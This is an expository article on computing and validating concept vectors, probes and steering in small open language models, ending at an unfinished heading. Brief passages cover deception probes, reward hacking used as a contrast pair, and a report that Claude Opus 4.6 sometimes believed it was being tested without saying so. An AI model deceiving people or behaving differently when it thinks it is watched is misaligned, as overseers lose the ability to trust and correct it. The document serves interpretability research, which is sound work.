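# Mapping concepts in small open language models with probes, steering vectors and decoded descriptions

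## Concepts as directions inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and many human concepts, such as honesty, fear, or the difference between French and English, seem to correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of those lists. Once researchers have found such a direction, they can measure how far a text lies along it, shift the model's numbers along it to see how the output changes, have a second model translate it into words, or compare it with the direction for another concept. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers use the terms feature vector, steering vector and semantic direction. The term "concept vector" covers all of these and means a direction that someone takes to represent a named concept.

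### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has roughly 8 billion parameters, also known as weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Its vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, according to its configuration file. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token of English text averages about 3.9 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

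The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is just a sum,

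$$h_\ell = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and each $o$ is what one layer added. After the last layer a final matrix converts $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the value of $h$, a list of numbers, for one token at one layer. Its width is the length of that list. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of the same width. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, according to a table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. A single token passing through Qwen3-8B therefore produces 36 × 4,096, or about 147,000, numbers, and a story of 500 tokens produces about 74 million. The number of layers is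 only loosely related to a model's size. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Because the number of layers varies between models, "layer 20" can be at a different relative depth in each.

Researchers look for directions rather than single entries in the list because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 1,712th entry to mean anything on its own. A direction mixes all 4,096 entries in fixed proportions, and a concept represented by a direction would still be represented by one after the rotation, only with different proportions.

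### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors follow a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This arithmetic was always less reliable than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, had 75% accuracy on one collection of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

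The modern version is the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording combines the claim that each feature is a single line with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim deeper, and it has two parts.

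The first part is that concepts combine by adding. When a sentence is both French and formal, its activation contains the French vector plus the formality vector. The other part is that intensity is length: a hint of fear adds a short stretch of the fear vector, and terror adds a long one. Together they give

$$h \approx b + x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_3 v_3 + \dots,$$

with one vector $v$ per concept, a number $x$ for how strongly that concept is present, and a constant offset $b$. One activation can hold many concepts at once this way. The example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is an input about the Matterhorn, whose activation would extend some distance along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" all at the same time.

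Both parts are in dispute. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues from steering experiments on ordinary language models that neither is reliable. He grants that some directions may well behave linearly in some contexts.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature is a linear direction, and Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. The weak form, that some features are linear directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose limiting each claim to one feature, under a stated definition, in a specific model, layer and dataset. A 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. They looked for the state of the board in the activations of OthelloGPT, an existing small network trained on records of the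 board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only the colour probes would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

Work with concept vectors needs only the local claim, which is fortunate, since only the local claim is testable.

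### Reading, steering and two measures

To read a concept from an activation, one takes the dot product with a vector $w$:

$$s = w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d,$$

where $d$ is the width. A high score $s$ counts as evidence that the concept is present. A rule of this kind is a linear probe; with a cut-off it gives a yes or a no.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

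$$h' = h + a\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a concept vector and $a$ sets the steering strength. Every later layer then computes from $h'$ instead of $h$. The reading and steering vectors have different letters because the best vector for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it.

The same $a$ is a larger push in some layers and models than in others, because typical activation lengths differ. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, therefore scale $v$ to length 1 and express the push as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer. At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B had to write a short social-media post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, the post was cheerful about hard work and determination. With a push of 0.5 toward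 "helplessness", the model wrote that people born into poverty rarely rise above it.

Combining the two formulas gives $w \cdot h' = w \cdot h + a\,(w \cdot v)$. Steering along $v$ therefore changes the probe's score at that same layer by a fixed amount, regardless of the text or how the model responds to the change. Because this shift follows from arithmetic alone, evidence about steering's effect on the model has to come from later layers or from the text the model writes.

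Two measures recur. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores their lengths. A probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text labelled as having the concept than to a random text labelled as lacking it. For example, 100 honest and 100 deceptive texts form 10,000 pairs of one honest and one deceptive text, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the honest text scores higher in about 9,000 of them. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off.

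### Why small and open models

There is no agreed line between small and large models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) notes that the range differs substantially between papers, and sets a cut-off of 3 billion parameters for "tiny" models. A convenient range for concept vectors is about 0.1 to 12 billion parameters, from models that run easily on a laptop to Gemma 3 12B, one of the larger models that still fit on a single good graphics card.

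An "open" model here is one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. This falls short of full open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, objects that open weights reveal the end result but not the steps that led to it. Research on concept vectors needs the weights because they let a researcher record any activation at any layer and change it while the model runs. A company that sells access to a model through a web interface usually returns only text.

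Experiments on small models are also cheap to repeat, and most of the useful checks on a concept vector involve repeating an experiment with other texts, another layer or another model. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Generating the two million short stories used to compute them cost about $500.

Public decoders turn an activation into words or into a short list of readable parts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about activations, with versions for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Training the Qwen version took ten hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, released pairs of models in which one describes an activation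 in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. The kitft collection *NLA Models* includes pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Sparse autoencoders break an activation into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list sparse autoencoders for Qwen 3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, among others. Each covers particular layers of a particular model (layer 14 of the 1.7-billion model, layer 18 of the 8-billion one), so in practice researchers often choose a model based on which decoders exist for it.

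Results on small open models leave much unknown about the largest ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models carry over to the most capable systems. Size matters even among small models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold with model size, while the number of concepts that responded to steering levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It isn't safe to extrapolate these trends to models a hundred times larger.

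Model size may not be the right variable. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task, in six models. How neatly a circuit could be isolated depended more on the model's type of attention than on its parameter count. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found only partial regularity among models that differ just in their random starting weights. In four sizes of a small model family, attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same point in training, but their position in the network varied considerably.

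A result on an 8-billion-parameter model can show that a method works in at least one model, or that it can fail in a particular way. A failure is more useful for studying other models, since it gives a reason to check them for the same fault. Some questions do not arise in the same form in small models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. That finding does not establish whether an 8-billion-parameter model has anything comparable.

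### Four criteria for the same concept

Suppose two researchers each compute a vector for fear, one from short stories and the other from first-person diary entries, and the cosine between the vectors is 0.6. It is then unclear whether they have found the same thing. Trott raises this problem for circuits and distinguishes five senses of "the same": two mechanisms may match in function, position, when they develop during training, relations to other components, or geometry. For concept vectors, four working criteria are useful. The vectors should pick out the same texts, have the same effects when added to the model's activations, receive the same description from a decoder, and have the same relations to other concepts.

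Picking out the same texts is the easiest criterion to check and probably the easiest to meet by accident. A vector for politeness and one for formality will sort business letters from chat messages about equally well. Only texts that have one quality without the other, such as a courteous note full of slang, can distinguish the two vectors.

Having the same effects is a stricter criterion, but it can also mislead. Steering toward "duty" may change a model's answers to moral questions in the same way as steering toward "good consequences" if both merely make the model moralise. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) addresses this with a competing-target test, which compares each vector with the matched vector for the rival concept on the same score. If a vector does no better than its rival, the test has not shown that the vector represents its own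 concept.

Agreement between descriptions is the loosest of the four. Decoders describe vectors in general terms, so they can give two quite different vectors the same description, such as "emotional, negative content".

A concept's vector should reflect how the concept relates to others. For example, both fear vectors should lie nearer to anxiety than to boredom. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) ran a similar check in mathematics, where definitions fix which concept builds on which. The vectors reflected part of that structure, but simple word statistics from the same texts already captured that part. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can show that "group" and "set" are related but not that the definition of one depends on the other.

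### Validity

All four criteria depend on whether a number tracks what it is said to measure. A probe for honesty can give the same scores every time and still respond to the length of the answer. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* notes that probes for ethical frameworks partly pick up surface features of the templates used to build the test questions. One standard safeguard is a control task that a probe could solve without using the property in question. If the probe does equally well on the control, its scores do not show that it measures that property.

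Units and the choice of data can also mislead. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an apparent link between steering and model size in a naive analysis, but no significant trend remained when the measure and the set of concepts were held fixed. Single neurons also looked highly selective for concepts on the data used to choose them, with a separation of about 6 on a standard scale. On fresh data, the separation fell to about 2, and several concepts did worse than made-up ones.

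Even a sound measurement may support a narrower claim than the researcher wants. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (a probe can read the concept from the activation) from its use (the model's later computation depends on it), and a probe tests only formation. Steering does show a causal effect, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) limits what can be concluded from that effect. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, the vector can be used to control politeness. It may still combine several concepts, be one of many vectors with the same effect, or work through a computation that the model never uses without steering.

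Researchers have no true fear vector to compare their estimates against, so the best they can do is apply checks that fail for different reasons. For example, two fear vectors might agree on texts only because both respond to exclamation marks. They would probably still differ in their effects when added to the model, or in their distances from the anger and joy vectors.

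## Choosing a contrast and computing a concept vector

The simplest way to compute a concept vector is to collect texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite, run both sets through the model, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. The two sets together are called the contrast, each set is a pole, and the resulting vector is the difference in means. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the judgement is in choosing the texts.

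### The procedure

The first step is to define the concept and its opposite. A single word is too ambiguous, so Scherbakov and colleagues wrote a sentence or two of guidance for each pair. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the guidance describes one agent that works toward the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit without achieving that objective.

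The next step is to choose texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses about the simplest kind, a template with one word swapped, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". These pairs match almost perfectly, but a vector built from them may capture little beyond the words "happy" and "sad". Scherbakov and colleagues used stories of 200 to 400 words. A language model wrote a setup with a protagonist and some constraints, then wrote two stories from it, one for each pole. Both stories share a topic and cast, so these largely cancel in the subtraction, while the wording varies much more than in a template.

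A story of 400 tokens produces 400 activations at every layer, and the researcher has to reduce them to one. Contrastive activation addition, a common version of difference in means, uses only the activation at the last token of each text, according to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations at every token after the first 50, by which point it is more likely to be clear which pole the story belongs to.

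The token position where activations are read can decide whether a vector works. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. All their prompts ended in the same header, a few formatting tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. When they took the difference in means at the marker that opens the header, steering succeeded 72.5% of the time for fears and 53.9% for moods. At the marker that closes it, two tokens later, the success rates were 5.9% for fears and 97.1% for moods.

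Choosing a layer can wait, because one pass through the model gives the activations at all of them. The last step is the subtraction, done separately for each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \bar h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \bar h_\ell(x).$$

Here $P$ is the set of texts with the concept, $N$ is the set with its opposite, and $\bar h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation of text $x$ over the chosen tokens.

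### The contrast defines the vector

Suppose the linear picture holds, so that an activation is roughly a constant offset plus a weighted sum of concept directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$. Then the subtraction gives

$$v \approx \Delta_1 u_1 + \Delta_2 u_2 + \Delta_3 u_3 + \dots,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much more of quality $i$ the texts in $P$ have, on average, than the texts in $N$. The offset drops out, and so does any quality that the two sides share equally. Every quality in which they differ stays in, whether or not the researcher intended it.

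The vector computed for a concept depends on what the concept is contrasted with. In a simplified example where only truthfulness and warmth matter, honest texts score 1 for truthfulness and 0.5 for warmth, and deceptive texts score 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the deceptive scores from the honest ones gives a vector of pure truthfulness. Tactful texts are mostly true but much warmer, scoring 0.8 and 1. Subtracting their scores from the honest ones gives 0.2 of truthfulness and −0.5 of warmth, which is mainly a vector for coldness. If the truthfulness and warmth directions are at right angles, the cosine between the two "honesty" vectors is only 0.37. Neither vector is a faulty measurement of honesty, because they measure different things. For this reason, Scherbakov and colleagues treat a vector as representing the pair of concepts rather than a single concept.

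Two contrasts for the same concept can produce very different vectors. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) computed two sets of deception vectors in Llama-3.1-70B, a model well above the small range. For one set, the model was instructed to deceive or to be honest. For the other, it had only an incentive to deceive, and a second model sorted its answers. Over the response tokens, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. At the last prompt token, the cosines were 0.052 and 0.008, so the vectors were almost orthogonal.

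The wording of the instructions also matters a lot. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. In each training example, the model appeared to state a plain fact after being told to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They tried only three layers, which partly explains the layer's small share. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, probes trained with the generic instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697, but the researchers picked that pair as the best of many after seeing the results.

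The same labels can produce different directions depending on which examples are used. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two vectors for "correct answer minus wrong answer", each averaged over 80 question pairs. One came from questions where the model assigned more probability to the correct answer, the other from questions where it assigned more to the wrong one. Their projections pointed in opposing directions.

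One can also subtract either the concept's opposite or something neutral. Subtracting negative sentences from positive ones gives a vector toward positivity. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) proposes averaging both poles and subtracting neutral sentences when the target is the whole topic. For politics, that gives a vector toward political content in general instead of toward one side.

Most unwanted differences between the two sides of a contrast are mundane. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as common ones. Adding more texts of the same kind won't remove such a difference, because it is present in every pair.

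### Rival recipes

**A word minus a baseline.** This method computes a concept vector from a single word, without stories or an opposite concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B the prompt "Tell me about X", recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted the mean over 100 unrelated common nouns. Each new concept takes one short pass through the model, so they could easily build vectors for 500 concepts. The method assumes that the word differs from the baseline nouns only in its meaning. Because each concept has only one prompt, the word's other properties, such as how familiar or concrete it is, don't average out.

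The 500 vectors seem to share something of this sort. The main axis of variation among them accounted for 18.4% of their variance and was almost parallel (cosine 0.97) to another direction. When read through the model's output vocabulary, that direction promotes "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. The prompt also asks for information *about* fear, not for fearful writing.

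Sofroniew and colleagues used a related method for emotions, subtracting the mean over all the other emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most emotions on such a list are negative, so a vector for calm mainly measures pleasantness, and that the vector changes whenever the list does.

To use the **leading principal component**, the researcher pairs the texts, takes the difference in activations within each pair, and finds the single direction that best accounts for those differences. This assumes that the concept contributes more to the differences than anything else does. The method doesn't determine the vector's sign, so the researcher has to check which end corresponds to the positive texts. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average first. If every difference is positive text minus negative text, that average is the difference in means, so subtracting it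 removes the main signal and leaves whatever varies most from pair to pair.

Davarmanesh and colleagues did not centre, and their principal components steered about as well as differences in means. But in *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used five kinds of vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B from Python to JavaScript, and the principal component produced no valid translations. All five kinds did about equally well for translation between human languages.

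**Recursive feature machines.** This recipe, the strongest in both comparisons, trains a flexible predictor and then asks which directions it relies on. It alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a nonlinear predictor $f$ that guesses the label of a text from its activation, by comparing it with the training examples. A matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts in the comparison. At the start, all directions count equally.
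2. For each training example, compute the gradient of $f$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the prediction fastest. Combine the gradients into a new matrix,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top},$$

and return to the first step.

After a few rounds, the concept vector is the leading eigenvector of $M$, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive. Unlike a plain difference in means, this recipe can use graded labels, such as product ratings from one to five. It treats whatever best predicts the label as the concept, so it is no better than the other recipes at separating the concept from a confound, such as length when all the deceptive texts are longer.

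Davarmanesh and colleagues compared five recipes on their 512 concepts. The table gives the average steering success for the worst and best of the four fixed tokens, and for a rule that picks a token at each layer based on the token's attention to the phrase that introduces the concept.

| Recipe (Llama-3.1-8B) | Worst fixed token | Best fixed token | Token picked by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
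| Recursive feature machine | 26.6% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Difference in means | 24.3% | 49.4% | 74.4% |
| Principal component | 24.2% | 49.1% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 26.8% | 55.1% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 27.3% | 40.2% | 50.8% |

Choosing the token by the attention rule instead of using the worst token tripled the success of difference in means. With the attention rule in place, switching to the recursive feature machine added less than four points. The gap grew when the labels also reflected how strongly the token attended to the introducing phrase, with the recursive feature machine reaching 94.8%. All these figures are somewhat inflated because each counts the best answer over several steering strengths. The contrast was also flawed, as only one side began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". All the fear vectors therefore probably capture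 some role-playing as well as fear.

**Directions from a sparse autoencoder.** One could also use the entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that matches the concept, but the concept may be spread over several entries. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, combined a sparse autoencoder with the difference in means. They kept the 1,000 to 10,000 dictionary entries (out of 131,072) whose average values differed most between the poles, rebuilt each activation from those alone, and took the difference in means of the rebuilt activations.

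Because they added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, their vector equals the ordinary difference in means minus the contributions of the entries that differed least. This should make only a modest difference, and the results on Llama-3.1-8B fit that expectation. At the best setting for each concept, which varied between concepts, the success rate rose from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for "AI coordination", but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. Each concept was tested on 50 prompts, so the drop for refusal amounts to one answer.

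Difference in means is a sensible default for most purposes. It has almost no settings to tune, and its failures can usually be traced to the texts, which anyone can read.

### One recipe, 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues applied the matched-story recipe to 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, from warmth against coldness to safe memory access against memory errors in code. For each pair, two language models wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten setups for every combination, which gave 1,000 stories per pole and 2,072,000 in all. The researchers then computed vectors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

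To test whether the vectors respond to anything outside the synthetic stories, they searched 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. For each pole, they took the 128 texts with the strongest response, and another language model judged whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and 1,025 to 1,030 pairs had at least 16 in a single source. Overall, only about half of the top-ranked texts passed. The search also did not measure how many examples the vectors missed.

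To test steering, a language model drafted 32 neutral prompts per pair. The researchers kept 24 usable prompts for each of 1,035 pairs and steered the instruction-tuned models toward each pole in turn. A judge gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying on topic and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. At the best layer and strength, the average steering score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. These are absolute scores, so they include whatever an unsteered answer would have scored by touching on the theme.

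A concept vector may separate the two sets of stories by vocabulary alone. In the English stories for "admitting error" against "hiding error", the word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories for one pole and in none for the other. A simple classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies separated the poles of the typical pair with an AUROC of 0.986. A high AUROC on these stories is therefore weak evidence that a vector has captured more than word choice.

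A better check replaced the 60 most telltale words with fillers such as "thing" and "place" and recomputed the vectors. For eight of the ten pairs tested, the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one. For "utilitarian push", the similarity dropped to 0.78. Most of the vectors therefore changed little without their most obvious words, though the test did not remove subtler differences in wording.

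### Good detection comes long before a stable direction

The number of texts a vector needs depends on its use. With 8 stories per pole, the vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate sets of 8 stories per pole, had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per pole, the AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997, and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93. Vectors from two halves of the full set, each with 500 stories per pole, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

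This last figure is the split-half agreement: divide the texts in two, compute a vector from each half, and take the cosine. It measures how far the direction depends on which texts happened to be in the sample. Simple arithmetic accounts for its growth. Each computed vector is the vector one would get from unlimited stories, plus noise from the particular stories used. The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of texts, a rate that *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves for difference in means when the set of comparison texts grows. Two independent vectors from $n$ stories per pole should then agree at about

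$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{1 + r/n},$$

where $r$ is the noise from a single story per pole, relative to the squared length of the true difference. The agreement at 8 stories implies an $r$ between 9 and 12.5. That predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

At 500 stories the same formula predicts about 0.98, lower than the measured 0.994 to 0.995, probably because the halves kept each story with its partner from the same setup, while the smaller samples drew the two poles independently. By this estimate, keeping partners together reduces noise about as much as using four times as many stories.

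The arithmetic also helps to explain why detection works well even with a noisy vector. If two noisy vectors have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the ideal vector, an angle of nearly 50 degrees. The noise is scattered over thousands of dimensions, and new stories from the two poles do not differ systematically along it. It makes the scores less precise without favouring either pole, and the component along the ideal vector still separates the stories.

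Some contrasts need many more texts than others. "Truthfulness against lying", "loyalty against betrayal" and "egoism against altruism" were among the slowest 5% to settle in all three model families, and in general pairs whose poles use similar words settled more slowly. These are often the concepts that people most want to study. By contrast, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that a vector for correct against incorrect answers stopped improving after about 50 examples. A small pilot can help estimate which pairs will need more texts, because pairs with a higher AUROC at 8 stories per pole also tended to settle sooner (rank correlation 0.77 to 0.82).

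Using more texts can also improve steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased.

High split-half agreement doesn't rule out that a vector depends on how the stories were produced, because both halves were produced the same way. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this dependence by leaving out one language, one genre or one story-writing model at a time. Vectors from the remaining stories classified the missing ones almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999 for languages, 0.999 to 1.000 for genres and 0.993 to 0.998 for writing models. But vectors computed separately from each of the two writing models' stories had a median cosine of only 0.87. Mixed halves of the same size agreed at 0.994 or better, so sampling noise can't explain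 the difference, and part of each vector reflects how a particular model writes about the concept.

The format of the stories had a smaller effect. The researchers presented the same stories in five formats: as plain text, after a heading that named both poles, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply, and as an assistant's reply to a request that named both poles. On average, vectors from different formats had cosines between about 0.90 and 0.98. Vectors for concepts about the manner of a response, such as verbosity, changed most, while the vector for "comforting against tormenting" hardly changed.

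A few dozen examples per pole are enough for sorting texts, provided the probe also works on texts from other sources. Comparing two vectors by their cosine takes a hundred or more per pole for contrasts like these, and any reported cosine should come with the split-half agreement of each vector. With 8 stories per pole, computing the same "honesty" vector twice from different stories would give a cosine of about 0.45, so a cosine of 0.45 between two "honesty" vectors is not evidence that they differ.

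## Testing whether a probe detects the concept

A difference in means can be used directly as a probe. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found it among the best detectors of several hundred concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Many researchers train a probe instead. A high AUROC is easy to get with either method, but it is harder to determine whether the concept produced it.

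### Training and scoring

Logistic regression, the usual method, turns the score into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a text with the concept and 0 for a text without it. The first part grows when the probe gives the right label a low probability. The second part, the regularisation, keeps the weights small. It matters because activations are so wide. With 4,096 entries per activation and fewer than 4,096 training texts, some linear rule will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if one assigns the labels by coin toss. Performance on the training texts is therefore worthless as evidence, and only held-out texts count. Logistic regression also takes account of how activations vary within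 each class, so its direction usually differs from the difference in means.

The researcher has to choose which tokens the probe reads. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used the last token of each prompt. Wu and colleagues trained on every token, giving each one the label of its text, and took the highest token score as the score of the whole text. That suits a concept that appears in a single phrase, but one stray token can trigger the probe. The best position varies between datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts. On HarmBench, a dataset held out of training, accuracy was 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the end of the header that follows it. On LLMail, another held-out dataset, accuracy was 71% at the end of the message and 29% at the end of the header.

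AUROC has a simple relation to how far apart the classes lie. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, then, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the gap between the two average scores, in standard deviations within a class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98. A fourth adds less than 0.02, so small differences near the top can hide large differences in separation.

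Measures that depend on a cut-off are harder to interpret when the data change. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations in question answering, and it had an F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.927. On a broader hallucination dataset, its F1 fell to 0.244, yet it still classified 71% of the texts correctly. Both results are possible only if the probe flagged very few texts. The direction may have been poor or the cut-off too high, and AUROC would help to distinguish these explanations.

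### Holding out whole sources

A probe can score well by recognising the topic or template if related texts appear in both the training and test sets. The minimum precaution is to keep related texts in the same set. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) grouped each human-written text with all the AI-written texts derived from it and put each group entirely in either the training or the test set.

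Splitting the data by group is often not enough to show that a probe detects the concept. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters on either correct or incorrect answers, then trained probes to tell the two versions of each model apart. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 in every case. Splitting by question lowered it by less than 0.02, but it fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

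Fomin held out entire datasets from a collection of 18, which contained 105,000 prompts. With an ordinary random split, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC was 0.912 when Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. The gap persisted on datasets that mixed both classes. Scherbakov and colleagues searched real conversations and web text, which serves the same purpose as testing on a held-out dataset.

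Pooling results across datasets can mislead, because a pooled AUROC assumes that scores from different sources are comparable. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated Fomin's test with 29 datasets. Within the mixed datasets, a nonlinear probe had an average AUROC of 0.844. With all their texts pooled, its AUROC was only 0.747, compared with 0.845 for a linear probe. The probes were retrained for each held-out dataset, and the nonlinear probes' scores were not on a common scale, so a score that marked a prompt as malicious in one dataset could be ordinary in another.

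### When the text gives the answer away

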